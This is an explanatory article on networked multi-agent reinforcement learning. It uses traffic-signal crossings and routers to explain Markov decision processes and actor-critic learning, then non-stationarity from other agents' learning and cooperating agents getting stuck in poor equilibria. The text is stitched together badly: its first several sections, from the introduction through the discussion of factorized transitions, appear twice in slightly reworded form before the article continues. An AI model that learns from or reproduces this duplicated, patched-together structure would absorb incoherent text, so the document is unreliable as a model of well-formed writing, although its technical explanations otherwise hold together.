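# Non-stationarity and coordination failure in networked multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what sharing information with neighbours does about them

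## Learning agents on a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical score. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. In the networked version, the agents are nodes of a graph, and each one directly affects only those nearby. Examples include traffic lights along a street, radios that compete for the same access points, and vehicles that drive in a close line, or platoon. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a central controller for such systems may be costly to install or may not exist.

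### One crossing

On a street with five signalled crossings in a row, the controller of one crossing can be treated on its own as a learning agent. Every few seconds it reads the state s, which here is the number of vehicles waiting on each approach. It picks an action a, the signal phase to show next, and then receives a reward r. A common reward is the negative of the total queue length, so shorter queues score higher. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) uses this setup for a simulated grid of 25 crossings. Each step lasts five seconds, an episode runs for 720 steps (an hour of peak traffic), and each agent chooses among five signal phases.

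The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of all future rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and five-second steps, a vehicle waiting six minutes from now counts about half as much as one waiting now.

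A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Its Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The state's value, V(s), is the average of Q(s,a) over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. Suppose that green for the main road has a Q-value of −80, green for the side road has −100, and the policy picks each half the time. The state's value is then −90, and the advantages are +10 and −10.

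Learning means changing the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, for example the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) for the expected return from the starting state. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change θ:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ Q(s,a) ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ]

The expectation E is over the states the policy visits, with early visits weighted more heavily, and over the actions it takes there. The term ∇ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. Multiplying it by Q(s,a) and averaging pushes the policy towards actions with high returns. Replacing Q with the advantage leaves the average unchanged and makes estimates from limited data less noisy.

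The agent does not know Q, so it has to estimate that as well. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good the actor's choices are. After each step, the critic moves its estimate Q(s,a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s',a'), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The actor then takes a small gradient step using the critic's estimate. Designers usually let the critic learn faster than the actor, so that the policy changes little while the critic evaluates it.

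### A row of crossings

A single agent controlling the whole street would need a Q-value for every combination of the crossings' states and actions, so its table would grow exponentially with the number of crossings. If each crossing has ten possible states and two actions, the table has 20 entries for one crossing, 3.2 million for five and about ten trillion for ten.

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, start from the observation that most of these crossings do not affect each other directly. Each agent i has its own local state s_i and local action a_i, and s and a without an index stand for the states and actions of all n agents together. Write N_i for agent i and its immediate neighbours on the graph. The transition probabilities then factorize:

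P(s'|s,a) = ∏ P_i(s_i'|s_{N_i}, a_i)

The product runs over all agents. Given the present states and actions, each crossing's next state is drawn independently from a distribution that depends only on the states in its immediate neighbourhood and on its own action. For crossing 3, these are the queues at crossings 2, 3 and 4 and the signal at 3.

The formula leaves out neighbours' actions, which matter in traffic because vehicles reach crossing 3 only when crossing 2 shows green. Qu and colleagues include only the agent's own action to keep the notation simple, but their analysis extends to neighbours' actions. Their traffic example, in which the agents are road links, needs that extension. Another option is to store each agent's last action in its state, so that it affects neighbours one step later. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues,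 2026) does this in a simulation of machines whose breakdowns affect adjacent machines.

The locality holds only for a single step. The queue at crossing 1 can affect crossing 2 after one step and crossing 5 after four, so an action may eventually change rewards far outside the neighbourhood. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) treats this spread as a central difficulty, even when the dynamics are local.

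## Learning agents on a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical score. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. In the networked version, the agents occupy the nodes of a graph, and each one directly affects only those nearby. Examples include traffic lights along a street, radios that compete for the same access points, and vehicles that drive in a close line, or platoon. A central controller could manage such systems, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* that it may be costly to install or may not exist.

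### One crossing

On a street with five signalled crossings in a row, each crossing might have its own learning agent as controller. Every few seconds, the agent reads the state s, here the number of vehicles waiting on each approach to its crossing. It picks an action a, the signal phase to show next, and then receives a reward r. A common reward is the negative of the total queue length, so that shorter queues score higher. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) used this setup for a simulated grid of 25 crossings. Each step lasted five seconds, an episode ran for 720 steps (an hour of peak traffic), and each agent chose among five signal phases.

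The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and five-second steps, a vehicle waiting six minutes from now counts about half as much as one waiting now.

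A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Its Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Averaging Q over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives the value of the state, V(s). The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. Suppose green for the main road has a Q-value of −80 and green for the side road −100, and the agent picks each half the time. The state's value is then −90, and the advantages are +10 and −10.

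Learning means changing the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, for example the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) for the expected return from the starting state. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change θ:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ Q(s,a) ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ]

The expectation E averages over the states the policy visits, with early visits weighing more, and over the actions it takes there. The term ∇ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. Multiplying it by Q(s,a) and averaging pushes the policy towards actions with high returns. Replacing Q with the advantage leaves the average unchanged and makes estimates from limited data less noisy.

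The agent does not know Q, so it has to estimate that too. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how good the actor's choices are. After each step, the critic moves its old estimate Q(s,a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s',a'), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The actor then uses the critic's estimate to take a small gradient step. Designers usually let the critic learn faster than the actor, so that the policy changes little while the critic evaluates it.

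### A row of crossings

Treating the whole street as a single agent, with one large state and one large action, makes the Q-function very large. If a crossing has ten possible states and two actions, its Q-function is a table of 20 entries. Five crossings together need 3.2 million entries, and ten need about ten trillion.

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, exploit the fact that most of these crossings do not affect each other directly. Each agent i has its own local state s_i and local action a_i, while s and a without an index stand for the states and actions of all n agents together. Write N_i for agent i and its immediate neighbours on the graph. The transition probabilities then factorize:

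P(s'|s,a) = ∏ P_i(s_i'|s_{N_i}, a_i)

The product runs over all agents. Given the present states and actions, each crossing's next state is drawn independently from a distribution that depends only on the states in its immediate neighbourhood and on its own action. For crossing 3, these are the queues at crossings 2, 3 and 4 and the signal at 3.

The formula omits neighbours' actions, which matter in traffic because vehicles from crossing 2 reach crossing 3 only when crossing 2 shows them green. Qu and colleagues leave these actions out to keep the notation simple, and their analysis extends to the case that includes them. Their own traffic example, in which the agents are road links, needs that extension. Another option is to store each agent's last action in its state, so that the action affects neighbours one step later. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in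 Networked Average Reward MARL*, do this in a simulation of machines whose condition depends on that of adjacent machines.

The locality holds for one step at a time. The queue at crossing 1 can affect crossing 2 after one step and crossing 5 after four, so an action may eventually change rewards far outside the neighbourhood. This spread is a central difficulty in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026), even though its dynamics are local. It is also why researchers often work with a larger neighbourhood than N_i. The κ-hop neighbourhood of an agent contains all agents at most κ links away, including the agent itself. On a long street it has 2κ + 1 members. On a large square grid it has 5 members for κ = 1 and 13 for κ = 2.

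Each crossing follows a localized policy π_i(a_i|s_i), which depends only on its own state (in some versions, also on nearby states). The agents make their random choices independently, so the joint policy is the product of the individual ones, called a product policy. This prevents two crossings from switching at random between two plans while always showing the same plan as each other.

A networked multi-agent MDP consists of agents on a graph, factorized transitions, a reward r_i for each agent, and the common aim of maximizing the discounted total of all agents' rewards. Qu and colleagues divide this total by n, which doesn't change the ranking of policies, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) maximize the long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

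If each agent instead maximizes its own reward, the same setting becomes a networked Markov game. *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of commuters on a road network, each of whom loses reward for time spent and for every vehicle on the same stretch of road. A single best joint policy generally does not exist here, because what helps one commuter may delay another. Joint policies are usually judged against a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. The Nash gap measures the distance from equilibrium as the most one agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. It also applies to agents with a common goal, where the gain is measured in the shared total.

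### Who affects whom, and who can exchange information

The graph in the transition formula is the dependence graph, which shows whose states and actions affect whose next state or reward. The communication graph shows which agents can exchange information, and it may be quite different. Two adjacent crossings may have no data link, while a cable may connect crossings at opposite ends of a city. In the wireless example of Qu and colleagues, two users are neighbours in the dependence graph when they share an access point, because packets they both send there at the same moment collide, but the collisions don't let them exchange what they have learned.

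In *Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value-Functions*, Jing, Bai and colleagues (2022) split dependence between agents into a state graph and a reward graph. They add an observation graph for the states an agent can read when it acts, and keep the communication graph separate. From the first three they derive a learning graph, which shows the information that training requires. For example, if vehicles run one way from crossing 1 to crossing 2, the signal at 1 changes the queue at 2, so the agent at crossing 1 needs data from crossing 2 to learn about that effect.

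*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) lets the dependence graph change with the agents' states, which suits mobile robots that affect each other only at close range.

### What each agent knows

Agents update their policies during training and act with the finished policies during execution. The two phases may merge, but when they are separate, an agent often has more information during training. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, note that some papers do not state which arrangement they use, which makes their methods hard to compare.

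Most work on networked agents makes one of two assumptions about what agents know. In the model of Zhang and colleagues (2018), every agent observes the global state and the joint action but only its own reward. The model has no dependence graph, since any action may affect anything. To make up for not knowing the others' rewards, agents exchange value estimates over a communication graph that can change from step to step. This assumption suits agents that share a view of the world but keep their preferences private. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines a shared state with local rewards and a changing communication graph, for networks where some agents may send false messages.

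The alternative is to give each agent only neighbourhood information. In Qu and colleagues' method, agents exchange data within κ hops during training, and afterwards each acts on its own state without communicating. Chu and colleagues' agents continue to receive messages from direct neighbours during execution. Their training is less strictly local, because it happens offline and can use recorded rewards from the whole network. Chu and colleagues object to global observation during execution because collecting data from a wide area adds delay and more chances of failure. With only a local view, however, an agent may receive the same observation in two situations that call for different actions. A guarantee that holds for agents with the global state therefore does not automatically hold for agents with a neighbourhood view.

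Independent learning is at the far end. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of its environment. The method of Qu and colleagues reduces to this when κ = 0. Independent learning needs little storage. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a 2012 survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives the example of seven agents with six actions each. Separate tables need 42 action values per state in total, while a table of joint actions needs 6^7, or 279,936. The independent learners in the survey observe the full state and share one reward, but they don't know which actions the others took.

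### Two crossings and two plans

In the smallest useful example, two adjacent crossings each pick plan a or plan b, which could be two timings of the green light along the street. Both receive the same reward. There are no queues and the state never changes, so the crossings only have to choose a joint action. Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the following payoffs.

| | Crossing 2 picks a | Crossing 2 picks b |
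|---|---|---|
| **Crossing 1 picks a** | 2 | 0 |
| **Crossing 1 picks b** | 0 | 1 |

Agents that learn together on a network face two problems. Non-stationarity means that the transition and reward probabilities one agent faces change during training as the other agents change their policies. Coordination failure occurs when agents with a common goal settle on a joint policy even though a better one is available. Solving one problem need not solve the other. Two crossings may reach plan a only after a long training period in which each kept making what the other had learned out of date. Two crossings that have both settled on plan b and stopped learning face a stationary environment, but they collect 1 when they could collect 2.

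## How other agents' learning changes what each agent faces

In the two-crossing game, crossing 1's payoff from each plan depends on what crossing 2 does. If crossing 2 picks plan a with probability q, crossing 1 earns an average of 2q from plan a and 1 − q from plan b. At q = 0.2, plan b is better, earning 0.8 against 0.4 for plan a. At q = 0.5, plan a is better, earning 1.0 against 0.5. The two plans are equal at q = 1/3, where both earn 2/3. When crossing 2 changes its policy, crossing 1's estimates of its own plans go out of date, even though the payoff table stays the same.

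The same happens to transition probabilities once there are states. Write a_{-i} for the actions of all agents except i, and π_{-i}(a_{-i}|s) for the probability that they choose those actions in state s. The next state depends on everyone's action, through p(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i}). An agent that takes only its own action into account faces an average over what the others might do:

p_i(s'|s,a_i) = Σ π_{-i}(a_{-i}|s) p(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})

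The sum has one term for each joint action of the other agents, weighted by that action's probability. The weights do not depend on a_i, because the joint policy is a product policy. The same formula gives the expected rewards, which are 2q and 1 − q in the two-crossing game.

The factor p(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i}) stays fixed during training, but learning changes π_{-i}, so p_i changes too unless the others' actions make no difference to the next state. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving-target problem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that an agent's expected return can rise or fall while its own policy stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, stress that the drift comes from the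 learning algorithm, not the task. For example, a single controller that chose both crossings' plans would face a fixed table with four entries.

### Lost guarantees and stale records

Q-learning is a single-agent method that moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s',a'), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Proofs that it converges rely on fixed transition and reward probabilities and on limits to the step size, the fraction of the way each update moves the estimate towards this target. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain that the step sizes must add up to infinity, so that learning can overcome a bad start, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the estimates settle. A step size of 1/n for the nth sample meets both conditions and gives a plain average of all samples so far.

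That average works well with a fixed partner but badly with a learning one. Suppose crossing 1 has tried each plan 1,000 times while q was 0.2, and q then jumps to 0.5. Its averages are 0.4 for a and 0.8 for b, and on average it must try each plan another 800 times before a overtakes b. With a constant step size of 0.1, six tries of each are enough, but the estimates never settle, because each new reward moves its plan's estimate a tenth of the way toward that reward. Similarly, in actor-critic methods, a critic that learns faster than its own actor may still lag behind when all the other actors are changing too.

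Learning can still succeed without a guarantee. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that single-agent algorithms suffice if the other agents follow fixed policies, even random ones. Independent Q-learning also often works in practice. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes this to shared rewards, which push every agent towards actions that are good jointly. But in the two-crossing game, both crossings receive the same reward, and at q = 0.2 it still pushes crossing 1 towards the worse of the two matching plans.

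Drift especially harms experience replay. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table, stores past steps as records (s, a, r, s') and trains on random batches of them, reusing each step many times. If the store spans much of training, its records come from many different versions of p_i. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) proposes correcting the mismatch with importance weights. Each agent also stores how likely the others' actions were at the time, and later multiplies the record's contribution by the ratio of the present probability to the old one. If q was 0.2 when crossing 1 stored a record and is 0.5 now, a record in which crossing 2 picked a gets weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and one in which it picked b gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average for plan a is then 0.2 × 2.5 × 2 = 1.0, the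 correct present value.

The tests used small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each of three or five soldiers. Uncorrected replay beat no replay in every setting, so stale data did less harm than a lack of varied data. The weights brought only a small gain, and only for networks without memory. As the agents explored less, most weights became tiny and a few dominated. The correction is also exact only when agents see the full state. It worked better to add the training step and the exploration rate to each agent's input, as a crude fingerprint of the other agents' policies.

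### Near and distant policies

When transitions on a network are local, the sum over everyone's actions gets smaller, and Chu and colleagues' one-step formula for agent i contains only the policies of its direct neighbours. On the five-crossing street, a policy change at crossing 5 therefore has no effect on crossing 3's next step, given the present queues at crossings 2, 3 and 4.

From the second step on, distant agents' policies affect an agent through its neighbours' states, so knowing the neighbours' current policies is not enough to predict the agent's long-run returns.

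Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, use the fact that other agents' influence on each agent often passes through a few variables. In their traffic simulation, these are four yes-or-no values for each crossing, recording whether a car is about to enter on each incoming lane. Given those values, the next local state does not depend on anything else outside the crossing, so other agents' learning changes the crossing's dynamics only by changing the probabilities of those values. Many different joint policies can produce the same arrivals.

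Some drift is also harmless. Suau and colleagues prove that an agent's best policy stays the same if, in every situation, the value of its best action exceeds that of the second-best by more than twice the largest change in value. In the two-crossing game at q = 0.5, plan a's value is 0.5 higher, so a remains the better plan under any drift that changes both values by less than 0.25.

Their experiments tested how closely agents need to track each other. Each agent trained in its own small simulator, which used a learned model of outside influences that stayed fixed until it was retrained. With 25 warehouse robots and 4 million training steps, training this model once at the start was enough, and retraining it every 100,000 steps made the results worse. With 25 traffic lights, the model needed retraining at least every million steps. In four-agent versions, agents that learned together in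 one full simulator often got stuck with poor policies, while agents in separate simulators improved steadily. Separate simulators may have helped partly by shielding agents from each other's random exploration. The method still needs a full simulator of the network to collect data each time the model is retrained.

### Hidden states and outside change

Partial observability can produce the same symptoms as non-stationarity. Suppose crossing 3 sees ten cars in its own queue but not whether crossing 2 holds twenty cars or none. The same observation and action then lead to different results on different occasions. If every agent stopped learning, the non-stationarity would end, but crossing 3 still could not see the queue at crossing 2. The two problems also interact, because what an agent can infer about a hidden queue from its local observation depends on the policies that produced the queue.

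Changes from outside the agents would also continue. In every episode on Chu and colleagues' simulated traffic grid, the main flows start to fade after 15 minutes and flows in the opposite direction take over, whatever the agents have learned. New roads or a lasting shift in demand would change the true dynamics p, which the agents' learning never does.

An agent that sees only rewards may have trouble distinguishing changes in the environment from the effects of the agents' own learning. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes and changed the rewarded target after 20,000. A detector that compared recent smoothed returns with earlier ones detected the change after about 104 episodes on average, but raised about 298 alarms before the target changed. Their own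 detector, which tracks how strongly the smoothed returns fluctuate, reduced these early alarms to about 11 but took about 251 episodes to detect the change. The same statistical test, applied to the raw returns, missed the change in two of three runs. The averages are rough because each condition had only three runs, but the early alarms suggest that an agent shouldn't treat every shift in reward as a change in the environment.

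### What sharing states, actions and policies can fix

Sharing neighbours' states helps with partial observability, since crossing 3 can then distinguish a full street upstream from an empty one. But the formula for p_i still averages over the neighbours' policies, so the drift remains. Chu and colleagues include states in their agents' messages to improve observability, and policies to reduce non-stationarity.

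Sharing the actions that neighbours took goes further. Given the full state and the joint action, the next state has probability p(s'|s,a_1,…,a_n), which does not depend on the agents' policies. This is the main idea behind multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each agent has an actor that receives only its own observation and a centralized critic that receives the observations and actions of all agents. Only training uses the critic, so agents can act alone afterwards. Old training data also regains much of its use, because each stored step now includes the actions that explain its outcome.

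In the two-crossing game, such a critic learns the payoff table itself, whose four entries, 2, 0, 0 and 1, never change. Crossing 1's choice of plan still depends on q and still flips at 1/3, but crossing 1 can respond faster when q changes. If its actor averages the table's entries over crossing 2's current choices, it gets 2q and 1 − q at the current q, with no old average to unlearn. The two crossings choose at the same moment, so neither can use the other's action when making its own choice.

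When a task has more than one step, the critic's values also change as other agents learn, because a Q-value includes all future rewards, which depend on what everyone will do later. Lowe and colleagues' critic therefore updates towards r_i + γQ_i(x',a_1',…,a_n'), where x' stands for the next observations and a' for the next actions. To compute those actions, it needs the other agents' policies, or estimates of them from observed behaviour. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that every policy change puts the values of both kinds of critic partly out of date. This corrects a 2019 survey, *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which treated the problem as solved once the critic knows everyone's observations and actions. Centralized critics still cope better, because the others' unseen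 actions no longer add noise to their update targets. However, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that they make the actor's gradient noisier, and more so as the number of agents grows.

On a network, a critic can predict an agent's next state from the states and actions in its neighbourhood alone, and can predict its next reward the same way if that reward depends only on the neighbourhood. Predicting rewards many steps ahead requires information from outside the neighbourhood.

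The remaining thing agents can share is their policies. If Q takes the other agents' policies as an input, the function to be learned stays fixed when those policies change, because only its input changes. For the two crossings, this means sending one number, q, but for neural networks it could mean sending millions of weights with no readable structure. Lin and colleagues avoid this by writing policies as program code, which a large language model reads to write a policy in response. They tested this on small coordination games and a grid-world task in which agents gather food together.

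Even if each agent knows the others' policies exactly, those policies can still change. Suppose crossing 1 plays a, crossing 2 plays b, and each tells the other. If both then switch to the best reply, crossing 1 moves to b and crossing 2 to a. They still earn 0, because each knew the other's current policy but not its next one. If they exchange policies and switch again, they return to where they started.

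### One learning router or two

*Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues, 2022) compared one learning agent with two on the same simulated packet-forwarding network. The network had 11 routers joined by 18 links, and one user requested data from one source at a steady rate. Each learning router used deep Q-learning to choose between two outgoing links. Its reward was the negative of the sum of the average round-trip time in seconds and four for every packet sent again. Training ran for 50 episodes of 60 seconds.

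In the first run, only router N3 learned, choosing whether to send requests to N6 or N9. In the second, N9 learned at the same time, choosing between N8 and N4. All other routers already used the best next link. N3's total reward per episode was lower and fluctuated more when N9 was also learning.

The result fits the moving-kernel account, since the delay that N3 measures through N9 depends on N9's choices. Tayeen and colleagues plot the difference but give no number for it. The comparison doesn't show whether N3's reward is lower because N9 is changing or because N9 chooses badly. A learning N9 makes bad choices early on and random ones while it explores, and a fixed N9 that chose equally badly would lower N3's reward too. A third run with such an N9 would have separated the two effects.

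A broader test put learning agents at four routers and compared them with a rule that always uses the link with the shortest delay until that link fails. The rule delivered 10 to 36% more data than the agents at five request rates, which ranged from 41% to 123% of network capacity. Possible causes are that round-trip times arrive late, routers cannot see where their paths overlap, and some routers get little data to learn from. Replay made the learning steadier, but rewards then stopped improving over training, as would be expected if the replayed records were stale.

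### Measuring the drift

Some measures are based on the agents' policies. Li and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For agent i, they take the largest divergence between the other agents' old and new joint policies over all observations. If it is at most δ, one update can change the agent's transition probabilities by at most an amount proportional to √δ. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) adds up how far an opponent's choices are from one fixed policy over all of training, which suits an opponent that changes only in small steps.

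The size of a policy change is an imperfect guide to its effect on other agents. When q moves from 0.2 to 0.5, the KL divergence is about 0.19 and crossing 1's best plan changes. When q moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the divergence is larger, about 0.51, but plan a stays best. In *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) bound how much a policy change in one group of agents can alter the returns of all the others. From this bound they derive an index of policy divergence and an index of reward volatility. The bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so it can far exceed the actual effect.

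Other measures are taken from the learner. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) used the variance of the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's estimate and its update target. The agents moved towards a single goal on grids of 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells, with 50 runs for each of 19 combinations of grid size and crowding. On small, sparsely filled grids, the variance was low and all agents usually reached the goal. As crowding increased, the variance rose and success fell sharply towards zero.

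Crowding also makes the task harder, so the correlation does not show that drift caused the failures. The variance also seems to miss some drift. In a further test, all agents shared one network and differed only by an identity number in their input. Without that number the variance stayed low, and Yamaguchi concluded that the drift had disappeared. But the shared policy still changed during training, so each agent's transition probabilities changed too.

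Other indirect measures have similar limitations. Suau and colleagues measured how badly each agent's model of outside influence predicted new data. In the warehouse, this error fell even without retraining because neighbouring robots became more predictable as they learned. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the randomness of one Q-learner's actions over a sliding window of 200 rounds while another agent learned alongside it. The randomness did not fall to near zero, whereas it would for a lone learner on a fixed problem. The paper interprets this as a sign of continued mutual adaptation but warns that it is not a test of stationarity.

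The harm from non-stationarity can be measured more directly when there is a comparison run in which the environment stays the same. *Tracking Drift* (2026), on reinforcement learning in changing environments, computes the performance lost relative to the same training without change, and the time needed to recover after each abrupt shift. For networked agents, the comparison run would keep the neighbours' policies fixed.

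## How cooperating agents settle on a poor joint policy

Agents with a common reward can settle on a poor joint policy even when they observe everything and know the exact value of every action. This can happen in the two-crossing game, where the state never changes, so both crossings observe it fully, and both can know the payoff table in advance.

### A landscape with two peaks

Let p be the probability that crossing 1 picks plan a, and q the same probability for crossing 2. The crossings match on plan a with probability pq and earn 2, and they match on plan b with probability (1−p)(1−q) and earn 1. Their expected reward is

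J(p,q) = 2pq + (1−p)(1−q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

and its gradient is (3q − 1, 3p − 1). Each crossing therefore gains by picking a more often only if the other picks it more than a third of the time, the same threshold as before.

Suppose both crossings start with a 0.3 probability of picking a, and in each round each changes its probability by 0.1 times its own slope. The slope is −0.1, so both move to 0.29, where the slope is −0.13, and then to 0.277. Their distance from 1/3 grows by 30% per round, and after nine rounds both always pick b and get a reward of 1. If they start at 0.4, the slope is 0.2, so they move to 0.42 and then 0.446, and after nine rounds both always pick a and get a reward of 2. The starting rewards were almost the same, 0.67 and 0.68. With very small steps, every start with p + q below 2/3 ends with both picking b, which is two ninths of all starts if p and q are drawn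 uniformly between 0 and 1.

A centralized learner would instead choose a probability for each of the four joint actions. Its expected reward is 2x_aa + x_bb, where x_aa and x_bb are the probabilities of the two matching pairs. This function is linear, so it has no suboptimal local maximum. Starting from always playing (b,b), moving a tenth of the probability to (a,a) raises the reward from 1 to 1.1, and each further tenth adds another 0.1. The two crossings can't make that move because they choose independently. If each picks a with probability 0.1, they match on a only 1% of the time and choose different actions 18% of the time, so the reward falls to 0.83. If they raise their probabilities of a together, they earn more than 1 only after both pass 2/3.

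The best policy, which is to play (a,a) every time, is a product policy, so restricting the agents to product policies doesn't rule it out. But under this restriction, the agents have to pass through worse policies to reach it, and an agent that follows its own gradient won't do that.

### What a Nash gap of zero means

Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this game to show the limits of decentralized learning, one of which is that a Nash gap of zero does not imply a good joint policy. When both crossings always pick b, each earns 1 and cannot earn more by switching alone, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero at the game's other two equilibria. When both always pick a, each earns 2, and at p = q = 1/3, each earns 2/3 whatever it does.

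### The same trap with local rewards

In the networked model of Zhang and colleagues, an agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, so the one-state game does not fit. Their networked version has two agents, each in state A, B or C. An agent in A can stay, for a reward of 1, or leave for B, for a reward of 0. Agents in B also receive 0. If both agents are in B, each moves to C with probability 0.9, but an agent alone in B usually has to wait there. An agent in C receives 10 per step and soon returns to A.

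The pair earns an average of 6.18 per step if both agents always leave A, and 1.87 if both always stay. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both start with a small enough probability of leaving, exact policy gradient drives that probability to zero. An agent that leaves alone gives up its reward of 1 while it waits. The pair benefits only if both leave, and the chance of that is the product of two small probabilities. The proof shows that such starting points exist, but not how many there are or whether real networks contain such traps.

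Each agent in this example sees only its own state, and seeing the other's state as well would change the result. Even an agent that always tries to stay slips into B in 1% of steps, and it then remains there for about ten steps. If the other agent could see this and left A at once, the two would meet in B with probability 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. A meeting gives the pair an average reward of 20, while the second agent loses only 1 per step for a few steps. Joining a neighbour in B therefore increases the total reward, and agents that see each other's states can learn to stop always staying. The one-state game has no neighbour's state to observe, so its agents can still get trapped.

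### A vanishing gradient at the worst policy

One might hope that gradient methods at least bring the Nash gap to zero. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample in which one agent can't see the state that matters. Agent 2 makes no decisions, but its state is L, M or R, in a row from left to right. Agent 1 chooses ℓ, which shifts that state one place to the left, or r, which shifts it one place to the right. At either end, a push outwards leaves the state where it is. The reward is 1 in L and R and 0 in M. Agent 1 never sees the state, so its policy is a single number p, the probability of ℓ. The long-run average reward is

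J(p) = 1 − 1/(1 + p/(1−p) + (1−p)/p)

At p = 1/2, the state spends a third of its time in each place and the reward is 2/3. The reward curve is symmetric around this point, so its slope there is zero, yet p = 1/4 earns more, 10/13 or about 0.77. The Nash gap at p = 1/2 is 1/3, because an agent that almost always picks r keeps the state at R and earns almost 1.

Compared with the agent's average behaviour, ℓ is better by 1/3 in L, worse by 1/3 in R, and no different in M. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so its gradient depends only on the average advantage, which is zero. Exact Q-values don't help, because the policy still can't respond to the neighbour's state. If agent 1 could see that state, it could pick ℓ in L and r in R and earn 1 in every step.

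However, p = 1/2 is the worst policy available, and gradient ascent moves away from it. A learner that starts at p = 0.49 drifts towards always choosing r. The example therefore shows that a zero gradient does not guarantee a small Nash gap when policies depend only on local states, but it does not show that learning ends with a large gap. Many learners do start at p = 1/2, because they begin with equal probabilities. With exact gradients they would stay there, but the noise in estimated gradients would dislodge them.

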